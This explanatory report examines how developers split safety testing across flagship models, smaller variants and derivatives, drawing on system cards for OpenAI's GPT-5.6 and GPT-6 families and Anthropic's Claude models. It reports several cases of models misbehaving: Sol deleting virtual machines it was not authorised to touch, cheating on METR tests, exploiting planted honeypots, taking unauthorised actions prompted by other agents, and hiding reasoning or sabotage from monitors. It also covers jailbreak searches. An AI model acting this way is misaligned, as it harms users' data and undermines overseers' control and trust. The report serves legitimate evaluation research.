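# How safety testing is divided among the versions of an AI model

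## What versions does a model have, and how is a model tested for safety?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns a user's text into an answer. A developer sets the weights by training the model. Software adjusts them little by little until the model predicts a huge body of text well, then adjusts them further until it answers helpfully and refuses certain requests.

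Developers usually release models in families. A model family is a set of models that share a name or generation and usually differ in size, cost and speed. The most capable released model in a family is the flagship. A variant is any other version that the developer itself makes, such as a smaller model, a later update or a version for a special purpose. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a flagship, Sol, and two cheaper variants, Terra and Luna. (A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a developer's published report on a model's testing and safeguards.) Versions that other people make from released models are called derivatives.

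Safety testing checks, preferably before release, whether a model could or would do serious harm, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Some tests need only a computer and a list of questions, while others take two months in a laboratory. Someone therefore has to choose which versions get each test, and others have to judge what the results mean for the versions that didn't get it.

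### A family of four

Real model families are untidy, so this report uses an invented one as its running example. A developer trains a flagship model, F, and offers it only over the internet from its own servers. The developer then distills F into a smaller model, S, and publishes the weights of S for anyone to download. A hosting company, which runs models on its own computers and charges for access, compresses S into Q, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. A bank also downloads S and fine-tunes it on transcripts from its help desk to produce T.

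| Version | Kind | Maker | Who could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | flagship | the developer | the developer, with full access; outsiders as ordinary users, or with whatever further access the developer grants |
| S | variant | the developer | anyone who downloads the weights |
| Q | derivative | the hosting company | the company; its customers, through the service |
| T | derivative | the bank | the bank, and anyone the bank lets in |

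The developer may never learn that Q and T exist. But some developers let customers fine-tune through the developer's own service, in which case the developer holds T and can test it. A developer can also compress its own model, and the 4-bit copy is then a variant.

### How one version becomes another

Quantization, the step from S to Q, rounds the model's weights. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. In a simple scheme, the software takes a block of weights, chooses a step size *s* for it, and replaces each weight *w* with the whole number *q* between −8 and 7 nearest to *w*/*s*. When the model runs, the computer uses *s* × *q* in place of *w*. With a step size of 0.02, a weight of 0.053 is stored as 3 and used as 0.06. A model with 8 billion weights shrinks from 16 gigabytes to a little over 4, which fits on a laptop. Simple quantization involves no new training,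 so Q is S with a small error in nearly every weight. More careful methods run some sample text through the model and choose the rounding that changes its outputs least.

Pruning removes weights. The software zeroes the weights that seem to matter least, often the smallest ones, or cuts out whole layers. Scattered zeros save time only on hardware that can skip them, which is one reason to cut whole layers instead. A short round of retraining usually follows to repair the damage. The invented family has no pruned member, though the hosting company could have pruned S as easily as it quantized it.

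Distillation is a different matter, because S is not a copy of F at all. It is a separate, smaller network that learns from F's outputs. The developer gives F a large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains S to produce them. Since the developer has full access to F, it can also use the probabilities that F assigns to each possible next word, and train S to make the quantity

Σ *p*<sub>F</sub>(*x*) log [*p*<sub>F</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>S</sub>(*x*)]

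as small as possible, where the sum runs over the possible next words *x*. The quantity is zero when the two models agree exactly. They only come to agree on the sorts of prompt that the developer chose, and a smaller network cannot match a larger one everywhere.

Fine-tuning, the step from S to T, continues training a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of data. For each of the bank's transcripts, the software compares what S would have written with what the employee wrote, and shifts the weights slightly to make the employee's words more likely. Full fine-tuning can shift every weight. Low-rank adaptation, a very common method that needs less computing power, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, it might train two narrow grids with 65,536 numbers in all. Fine-tuning is also one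 way developers teach a model to refuse, so the bank is changing S with the same kind of tool that helped teach S to refuse.

### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Safety tests measure a model's capability, behaviour and safeguards, which are easy to confuse. Capability is what the model can do when nothing restricts it, such as finding the mistake in a failed virology experiment. Behaviour is what it tends to do, such as whether it refuses a request for malware and whether it tells the truth when a lie would please the user. Safeguards are the protections around the model, including monitoring, the closing of abusive accounts, and classifiers, which are programs that scan a conversation and block harmful parts of it. Refusals that a developer trains into the model count as behaviour.

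The distinction matters in practice because refusals can hide what a model is capable of, and safeguards can hide how it behaves. A model that refuses a dangerous task scores zero on it, even if it could have done the task. Developers therefore measure capability on a helpful-only version, an internal version without refusal training. OpenAI (2025) called such versions "pre-mitigation" in its report on the small model o3-mini. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, several of the biology scores come from a helpful-only version because refusals would have lowered them, though even that version occasionally refused. Measuring behaviour requires removing the safeguards instead, so OpenAI switches off its system-level safeguards when it checks how often GPT-5.6 models produce content that its policies forbid.

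Two versions can differ in only one of the three. The clearest example is Fable and Mythos, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity; vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. The two can differ greatly in how much they help with cyberattacks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on Anthropic's test of known flaws in the Firefox browser. When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does, and published no cyber capability scores for it. The weights of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are identical, so a test of the weights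 alone would have found no difference.

An ordinary update can also affect a model's capabilities, refusals and safeguards differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model equalled or beat its predecessor, Opus 5, on every cyber capability test. When tested as an agent, carrying out many-step tasks with software tools, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model compared. Its cyber safeguards enforced the same policy as before, so someone who looked only at the policy would have seen no change.

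In the invented family, S may have less knowledge than F and still refuse just as often. Training T on the bank's transcripts about lost cards adjusts the same network that produces the refusals, so T's behaviour could change even though its knowledge of virology does not. Classifiers that the developer runs on its own servers don't cover Q when another company hosts it, so that company's customers depend on whatever protection it installs. Some safeguards can't be transferred unchanged from one model to another. OpenAI, for example, uses classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it writes, and has to train and tune them separately for each model because the patterns differ.

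### The kinds of test and what they take

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with automatic scoring, and it is cheap to run. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2 (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a thousand answers of a thousand tokens each would cost about $40, or $400 if the model reasons at ten times that length before answering. Grading adds to the cost, and a smaller model costs less. Nearly all the labour goes into writing the questions, which can be reused to test every later model for only the cost of the computing. For one test of laboratory know-how, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write out 52 procedures they had used themselves, with three questions on each, and then had 12 other experts answer the questions to set a human baseline.

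Automated tests of agents take more machine time. ExploitGym, a public benchmark that Anthropic used on Mythos 5.1, has 869 real software flaws, and the model has a limit of either two or six hours to turn each into a working attack. If every attempt took six hours, one full pass would take about 5,200 hours in total, though many attempts can run at the same time.

Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or software, for inputs that make a model or its safeguards fail. It has no fixed list of questions, so it has no natural stopping point. For the GPT-5.6 release, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 970 graphics processors running nonstop for a month, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. Four outside companies also attacked the safeguards for more than a month.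 Testers from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, though they had more inside information than a real attacker would have. Gaining any confidence that a model has no such weaknesses takes much longer than finding one.

Human red teaming also requires a lot of reading afterwards. Trajectory Labs, one of the companies that tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, worked for about 74 hours, sent more than 6,500 requests, and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic then read the transcripts and found that one of the 11 was permitted work, six had produced no working exploit, and in the other four the testers had needed a second, weaker model to finish the task.

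Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. Some are benchmarks or agent tests like those described above, but in the most direct ones, people work with the model themselves. In expert red teaming for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic had over a dozen specialists in fields such as virology and biosecurity try to plan a catastrophe with the model's help and rate that help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model would save an expert meaningful time.

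An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who do not. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours, spread over up to three days, to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders checked each protocol for 18 fatal mistakes and found an average of 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The participants' time alone could total 448 hours. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a later Anthropic exercise of similar size, which had 16 people on each of two scientific scenarios and the same 16-hour limit.

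Tests with novices take longer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study done entirely at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background worked through written biology tasks over two months, and 47 others with technical training did coding tasks, typically one each. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a study in which 153 near-beginners worked in a real laboratory over eight weeks, with or without AI help. Full attendance at all 39 four-hour sessions would take nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time, or about twelve working years, not counting staff, materials and the laboratory.

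### Why the costly tests cannot follow every version

Running the laboratory trial separately on F, S, Q and T would take four times as many hours as running it once. Each trial would also need new recruits, because people who have done the tasks once are no longer beginners. Specialists are even scarcer than beginners, and Anthropic relied on two experts for the chemical side of testing Mythos Preview.

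Time for testing is as scarce as labour. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, the one for Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and the announcement of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. An eight-week trial that began on 1 September would have ended less than two weeks before the November announcement. Human tests already lag behind the development of a single model. Because they take so long, Anthropic ran them for Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot (the weights as saved at one moment of training) and used automated tests to check that the snapshot was comparable to the released model.

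Repeating tests might also reveal less than it seems to. In the virus protocol task, ten people using Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 fatal mistakes, while ten people using the older Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6. The earlier group had four days instead of three, and Anthropic warns that such conditions may explain some of the differences. Groups this small can reveal a large effect, but they are poorly suited to distinguishing S from Q. The laboratory trial cannot distinguish versions at all, because participants in the AI group could switch freely among models from three companies.

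Developers limit how often they run the most demanding tests. Anthropic states that it may skip uplift trials and other high-effort work for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. This is reasonable if less demanding tests reliably identify those models. Developers can also reuse some findings that took a lot of work. For GPT-6 Astra, a later flagship, OpenAI reran jailbreaks that testers had spent weeks finding in earlier periods, using them as something close to a benchmark. Old attacks test only for old weaknesses, however, and OpenAI also ran new automated searches.

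None of this helps much with derivative models. The bank has no virologists, no helpful-only version of T and probably no red team. It has the developer's system card, which describes F at length and perhaps S more briefly. How much can anyone infer about S, Q and T from the results in that card, and which tests does somebody have to run again on each?

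## What did OpenAI test on each model of its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families?

OpenAI published its system card for the GPT-5.6 family on 9 July 2026. The flagship, Sol, has two variants, Terra and Luna, and Luna is the cheaper and faster of the two. Both correspond roughly to S in the invented family, although outsiders can't download them. OpenAI describes the training of the whole family in the same few paragraphs, which don't mention distillation, so a reader can't tell whether Luna learned from Sol's outputs.

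OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets two levels of concern, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a High model could give a novice real help creating a known threat, and a Critical model could enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, and a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, the ability to do AI research. OpenAI treated Sol, Terra and Luna as High in biology and cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement. OpenAI had never before rated a smaller member of a model family High. Each High model must have safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient for its risks.

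### The GPT-5.6 tests, model by model

In the table below, "reported" means OpenAI gives a result for that model or for all three together. "Not run" means OpenAI says it left the model out. "No written result" means neither the text nor the tables give a result, though OpenAI may have run the test or plotted the model in a chart. The results are for the July versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card dated 6 August, covers later versions of Sol and Luna.

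| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts from real chats | reported | reported | reported |
| Harmful requests that combine text and images | reported | reported | reported |
| Simulated deployment in ChatGPT | reported | not run | not run |
| Simulated deployment on OpenAI's own coding work | reported | not run | not run |
| Not overwriting a user's data | reported | reported | reported |
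| Asking before risky actions on a computer | reported | reported | reported |
| Jailbreaks over several turns | reported | no written result | no written result |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in outside content) | reported | reported | reported |
| Health questions | reported | reported | reported |
| Long simulated chats on mental health and self-harm | reported | reported | reported |
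| Factual errors | reported | ranked by size only | ranked by size only |
| Whether a monitor can follow the model's reasoning | reported | no written result | no written result |
| Whether the model can control its written reasoning | reported | reported | not run |
| Reasoning about how it will be graded | reported | no written result | no written result |
| Bias according to the user's name | no written result | no written result | no written result |
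| Biology, High level (four tests) | reported | reported | reported |
| Biology, Critical level (three tests) | reported | no written result | no written result |
| Hacking challenges and exploit benchmarks (five tests) | reported | reported | reported |
| Cybersecurity, Critical level (one test) | reported | no written result | no written result |
| AI self-improvement (five tests) | reported on four | reported on three | no written result |
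| Capability and alignment tests by outside organisations | reported | no written result | no written result |
| Trained refusals in biology and cybersecurity | reported | reported | reported |

Cost explains only part of this division. OpenAI ran most of the fixed, automatically graded question sets on all three models, including 350 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk. The results from outside specialists all concern Sol. But the test of whether a model can control its written reasoning, which has over 13,000 tasks, is also automatic, and OpenAI ran it only on Sol and Terra. It gave no reason for leaving out Luna.

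The deployment simulations are also largely automatic. For the ChatGPT simulation, OpenAI took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, the previous flagship, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the new replies. This gives an estimate of how often a model will break the rules in ordinary use. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 Sol replies would violate its harassment policy, and that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI says it tested only Sol because it was still expanding its use of the method. The card gives no such forecast for Terra or Luna, and their scores on difficult prompts can't substitute for one, because OpenAI chose those prompts for being hard.

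The second simulation used coding tasks from inside OpenAI. Sol sometimes took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. It did so rarely, but more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored its staff's use of Sol. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is part of the cause, but doesn't report in the card whether Terra and Luna are as persistent.

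Five outside organisations tested Sol's capabilities or alignment: SecureBio; Irregular, a security company; METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete; Apollo Research, which looks for deception; and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Some of their findings went beyond OpenAI's own. UK AISI reported that Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. METR caught Sol cheating so often that it didn't consider its measurement of Sol's abilities robust. According to OpenAI, all these evaluations used Sol or an unreleased version of it.

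### Missing results and the reasons for them

OpenAI says it left a model out of two evaluations, the deployment simulations and the test of controlling written reasoning. Where it gives only Sol's result for other tests, it doesn't say whether it tested the other models. In the introduction, OpenAI states that neither Sol nor Terra could carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets in testing, but the cybersecurity chapter describes such attempts only by Sol. Either OpenAI also tested Terra and didn't describe those runs, or it inferred the statement about Terra from Sol's results.

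OpenAI does use that kind of inference for the Critical level in cybersecurity. In its main test at that level, VulnLMP, a model spends days searching widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers, for new flaws and trying to turn them into attacks. Sol found credible leads and gained partial control in some cases, but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI extends this result to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and did worse on easier tests, such as a set of 63 hacking challenges, of which Sol solved 96.7%. Terra came between Sol and GPT-5.5, and Luna between GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-5.4. The three models ranked in the same order on ExploitGym, the benchmark of software flaws. Since Luna did worse than Sol on two quite different tests, it would be surprising if Luna succeeded at a much harder one where Sol failed.

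For biology, OpenAI concludes that none of the three models is Critical, but it gives scores only for Sol and doesn't explain why those scores are enough to judge the other two. Sol fell well short of the threshold on two of the three tests. It picked the right protein in 7.6% of cases, against a threshold of 30%, and its DNA designs beat those of a free tool in 13.7% of cases, against a threshold of 90%. It came closer on the third test, predicting how well variants of a harmless virus would package, where it scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600.

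Alignment tests are different, because a less capable model isn't necessarily better behaved. An appendix added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 22 September gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on several alignment tests. In one, the model faces a very hard hacking problem and can exploit a honeypot, a planted shortcut that it isn't supposed to use. With safeguards off and reasoning effort at its maximum, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the honeypot in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%, while Luna tried in 19.7% and succeeded in 9.9%. Assuming that Luna behaved like Sol would have overestimated its rate of attempts threefold. Luna's attempts also failed more often, with only half succeeding, so it may have tried less often partly because it was less able to see the shortcut. These figures appeared 75 days after the July card, and the written results don't include GPT-5.6 Terra.

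### Scores that point both ways

Model size predicts some of the scores that OpenAI reports for all three GPT-5.6 models, but not others. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't overwrite the user's data | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Doesn't overwrite data and completes the task | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Difficult prompts: gore | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
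| Difficult prompts: extremism | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Long simulated chats: self-harm | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.905 |
| Prompt injection through search and software tools | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
| Safe replies to severe biology requests | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| Safe replies to cybersecurity requests from real use | 0.981 | 0.987 | 0.986 |

Testing only Sol would underestimate Luna's failures as a coding agent and overestimate the smaller models' failures on self-harm. As a coding agent, Luna failed to protect the user's data in 27% of cases, compared with 17% for Sol. OpenAI notes that its larger models generally do better at this. The self-harm test uses a simulated user who keeps pushing over a long conversation, and measures the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. Roughly 14% of Sol's messages broke the policy, compared with 5% of Terra's and between 9% and 10% of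 Luna's. The conversations are deliberately difficult, so these aren't the rates that users would see.

On the difficult prompts from real chats, Terra scored above Sol in seven of eight categories and Luna did so in six. But most of the gaps are tiny, and OpenAI gives neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error. All seven models' extremism scores would fit a set of as few as 53 prompts, in which case Sol gave two bad answers and Terra and Luna gave one each. The gore scores would fit a set of as few as 65, with 46 good answers from Sol, 39 from Terra and 38 from Luna. If the sets are that small, even the gap on gore could easily be chance. The scores support only the rough claim that the smaller models refuse harmful requests about as well as Sol does.

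The smallest model is also not always the least capable. Terra had the highest score of the three, 84.1%, on multiple-choice questions about biological know-how that is hard to find in writing, when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Terra's low score on the test of controlling written reasoning is good news, because a model that can't shape its reasoning will have more trouble hiding things from a monitor. Sol controlled its reasoning more often than GPT-5.5 did, succeeding in 1.3% of its longer pieces of reasoning, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

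### Red teaming without a breakdown

OpenAI reports its most labour-intensive safeguard testing only as totals. It doesn't say how it divided the 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searches, or the work of the four outside companies and UK AISI, among the models. The testers used a special connection that mirrored the product's behaviour, but OpenAI doesn't name the model or models behind it.

One published result from the automated searches indicates which model was attacked. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak the searches had found and tried it on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks. Sol solves 83.6% without a jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced the model's ability, and the comparison implies that Sol was the target. With safeguards on, the attack at first succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, then on 0% after OpenAI strengthened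 the safeguards. The 0% applies only to this attack, and UK AISI expects further red teaming to find more jailbreaks similar to those it has already reported. OpenAI gives no corresponding rates for Terra or Luna.

This gap matters more for Luna than for Terra because Luna lacks one of Terra's safeguards. All three models have a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking and a slower reasoning model then decides what to block. Sol and Terra, but not Luna, also have the classifiers that read internal activity, which can pause an answer midway. OpenAI attributes such differences to the models' capabilities, which is reasonable in principle, since a weaker model needs less protection for the same level of risk. But it gives only one set of detection rates for the monitor, which caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in a test set and 80.6%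 of the cybersecurity cases. It doesn't say whether the rates are lower without the extra classifiers, or by how much.

### The GPT-6 family: a card for Astra and an appendix for the rest

OpenAI released the GPT-6 flagship, Astra, on its own on 3 September 2026, with a full card. Sol and Luna followed on 22 September and are covered in an appendix to that card. Sol was the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, but GPT-6 Sol is the cheaper alternative to Astra. Luna is again the cheapest model. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that OpenAI trained the two models with methods similar to Astra's.

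Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI rated Sol and Luna High, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, and gave them the safeguards described in the July card for those earlier models. If Luna has exactly the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Luna, it also runs without the classifiers that read internal activity. For Astra, OpenAI also monitors all use of software tools by outside customers for signs that the model is acting against its instructions.

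The appendix reports both smaller models' results for difficult prompts, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, factual errors and a set of alignment tests. Unlike the July card, it also has a jailbreak table with margins of error and separate columns for the smaller models. For this table, OpenAI turned off the production safeguards and used attacks that automated attackers had designed to break earlier GPT models. The figures are the percentage of attacks that each model resisted.

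| Subject of the attack | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

About 2% of the severe biology attacks worked on Astra and 27% worked on Luna. The margins of error are only a few points, too small to explain the gap, so Astra's result alone would have given a badly wrong idea of Luna. On cybersecurity, however, Luna resisted more attacks than GPT-6 Sol did. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate. All three models did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, on which 89.7% of the severe biology attacks worked. That comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol, because the attacks were aimed at earlier models.

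In another alignment test, OpenAI gave the models a browsing task in which they could come across a message board where other agents appeared to be suggesting improper actions. GPT-6 Sol tried to communicate in 26% of the runs in which it found the board and carried out an unauthorised action in 11%. Astra tried to communicate about as often but took no unauthorised action. Luna did neither, but its result is hard to interpret. It found the board in only 76% of its runs, while every other model found it in at least 96%. OpenAI excludes runs in which the model never found the board, so those runs alone don't explain Luna's result, but a model that explores less may also engage less with what it finds.

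#### What OpenAI left out for Luna

OpenAI tested Luna directly on its automated cybersecurity benchmarks. In July, it had relied on an inference from Sol to assess Luna against the Critical level. In an internal test, the models had to produce working attacks on recently disclosed flaws. Astra succeeded in 31.5% of cases, Sol in at most 5.5%, and Luna in none. On the public version of the test, which uses older flaws, Sol scored 81.7% and Luna 43.4%. OpenAI suspects that these scores are too high because the models may have seen the flaws during training. The internal test is better evidence because its flaws are more recent.

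In biology OpenAI did the reverse, running the Critical tests on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6 Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High tests. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 Sol is below Critical and GPT-6 Luna is weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6 Luna is below Critical too. This is an actual reason, which the July card lacked for GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, but its weakness is that a model can do better on one kind of test than the other. The High tests mostly cover mistakes in laboratory work, while the Critical tests require the model to predict or design biological molecules and systems. In the July results, for example, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol at finding faults in laboratory procedures, although OpenAI thinks noise might explain the difference. Yet GPT-5.5 picked the right protein in only 0.4% of cases, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

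Still, Luna trailed on four tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol was far from most of the Critical thresholds. On a test of predicting how changes affect a particular protein, for example, Sol scored 0.30 and the threshold was 0.60. To reach those thresholds, Luna would have to be much better at molecular biology than Sol, which beat it at everything OpenAI compared. That is unlikely, and a few automated runs on Luna would be enough to check.

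OpenAI also omits Luna from the test of how well a model can control its written reasoning. It says this is "in line with previous system cards" but doesn't explain why, and neither does the July card. The result for GPT-6 Sol suggests that the test is worth running on each model. On reasoning of about a thousand tokens, Sol followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 23.2% of cases and Astra in 60.9%, and Luna's rate can't be inferred from those two numbers. The written results of the simulation on internal coding work, which covered 50,319 tasks, also concern Sol and not Luna, and OpenAI gives no reason.

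The appendix gives no results from outside evaluators for either smaller model and describes no new human red teaming of them. A week later, OpenAI did commission human red teaming of dots, a line of always-on personal agents that run on Astra. Internal and external testers tried to trick dots into leaking data or acting without permission, and as a result OpenAI changed its rules on when a dot must ask the user. In a separate automated test, the agents received 50,000 emails, 16,600 of them hostile, and none of the attacks succeeded. Human testers therefore attacked Astra again in a new product, though its weights had not changed, while the card describes no such testing of the two smaller models, whose weights were new. This makes some sense, because an agent that reads email all day is easier to attack than a chatbot. But it means the amount of testing depends more on a product's expected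 risk than on the number of models.

#### Users under 18

OpenAI tests how well a model follows stricter rules for users it knows or believes to be under 18, in six areas: sexual content, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. GPT-6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. GPT-6 Luna scored higher than GPT-5.6 Luna in five and lower on self-harm. OpenAI describes the drop as not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain it, though a small test could also miss a real decline. These results compare each model with its own predecessor, so Luna's improvements don't show that it has caught up with Sol.

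#### Later cards and addenda

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, is a separate card for an update of both models. It has its own sections on under-18 users, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and adds a mental-health benchmark that the September appendix didn't have. For obeying restrictions, it lists only tests of whether the models respect warnings and an automatic reviewer that can veto risky commands, and it leaves out the honeypot. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another addendum for Luna, dated 29 October. It also lists a system card for GPT-6 Cyber and an addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, which are both special-purpose versions.

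GPT-6.1 Terra has no full system card. Its results are in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, which covers most of what the September appendix covers and does include the honeypot. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that the model performs on par with GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional computer work, at a tenth of Astra's price per token. Astra's lead in cybersecurity doesn't extend to every kind of task, and a cheap model that can operate a computer that well could do a good deal of damage by mistake.

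OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers new versions of both Astra and Sol. It includes a section on how OpenAI uses the two models internally. The corresponding section in September covered only Astra.

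## What do other developers report about their smaller models?

Anthropic publishes a full system card for each of its smaller models, whereas OpenAI often covers a smaller model in the flagship's card or an appendix to it. Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026, is Anthropic's small, fast model. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, both released in September, rank above it, and Fable and Mythos, two releases of a single model, rank above those. Anthropic (2026) summarises the cards on one page of its Transparency Hub, so readers can see which tests it ran on one model and skipped on another.

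The table below adds two older cases. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covers a cheaper and faster version of Grok 4, and *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft tested three small models that anyone could download. "None described" means the developer mentions none in these documents. Anthropic's full cards contain more tests than its summaries.

| Model | Own card | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Outside testers | Human red teaming | Reason for doing less |
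|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | shared with Fable 5.1 | biology, hacking, AI research | METR and others | yes | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | biology, hacking, AI research | METR | yes | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | yes | biology, hacking, AI research | none described | none described | less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | yes | biology (automated only), hacking, AI research | none described | none described | not at the frontier |
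| Grok 4 Fast | yes | biology, chemistry, hacking, persuasion (all automated) | none described | none described | none given |
| Phi-3 (three sizes) | one report for all three | none described | none described | yes, in repeated rounds | – |

### Haiku 5.5 beside Opus 5.5

Anthropic saved the most effort on biology. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: a CB-1 model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while CB-2 concerns new weapons. For CB-1, Anthropic ran four automated tests on Haiku 5.5 and none with human experts or participants, because the model "is not at the frontier". Haiku did about as well as the older Sonnet 5 or better, but worse than Opus 5. Anthropic treats it as a CB-1 model anyway and gives it the matching filters, so an expensive human trial could have justified looser safeguards at this level but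 hardly stricter ones.

Anthropic assessed Haiku against the CB-2 threshold by comparing it with larger models. It had already found that Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 fall short of the threshold, and it estimates that Haiku is well below all three. Contrary to that ranking, Haiku beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of a test that involves predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Haiku then struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences, so the advantage may matter little in practice, but nothing in the larger models' scores indicated that it existed.

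The experts who red-teamed Opus 5.5 found problems that an automated test could easily miss. The model had trouble coming up with original ideas. It sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and it made scientific errors that users without the right expertise didn't notice. Anthropic has no similar account of people working with Haiku on biology, although it did find that Haiku struggles with long, open-ended research tasks.

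Anthropic tested Haiku's cybersecurity skills directly, with its safeguards off, and it scored far below Opus and Sonnet. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that a pre-release version of Haiku completed 3.3% of a set of multi-stage hacking challenges, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5 and 46.1% for Sonnet 5.5. In another test, on known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Haiku ran code of its choice in only four of 410 attempts. So Anthropic gave Haiku somewhat lighter cyber safeguards than its other recent models. They allow more defensive work than Sonnet's do, but still block penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weak points.

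#### Tests of behaviour

Anthropic appears to have cut back much less on tests of behaviour. It notes that a less capable model can still act in ways its developer didn't intend, and it tested whether Haiku could do something harmful alongside its assigned work, such as leaving a back door in a computer system, without alerting an automated monitor. Haiku almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. When its reasoning was hidden, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Haiku often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts, so the low figure reflects both better behaviour and less skill.

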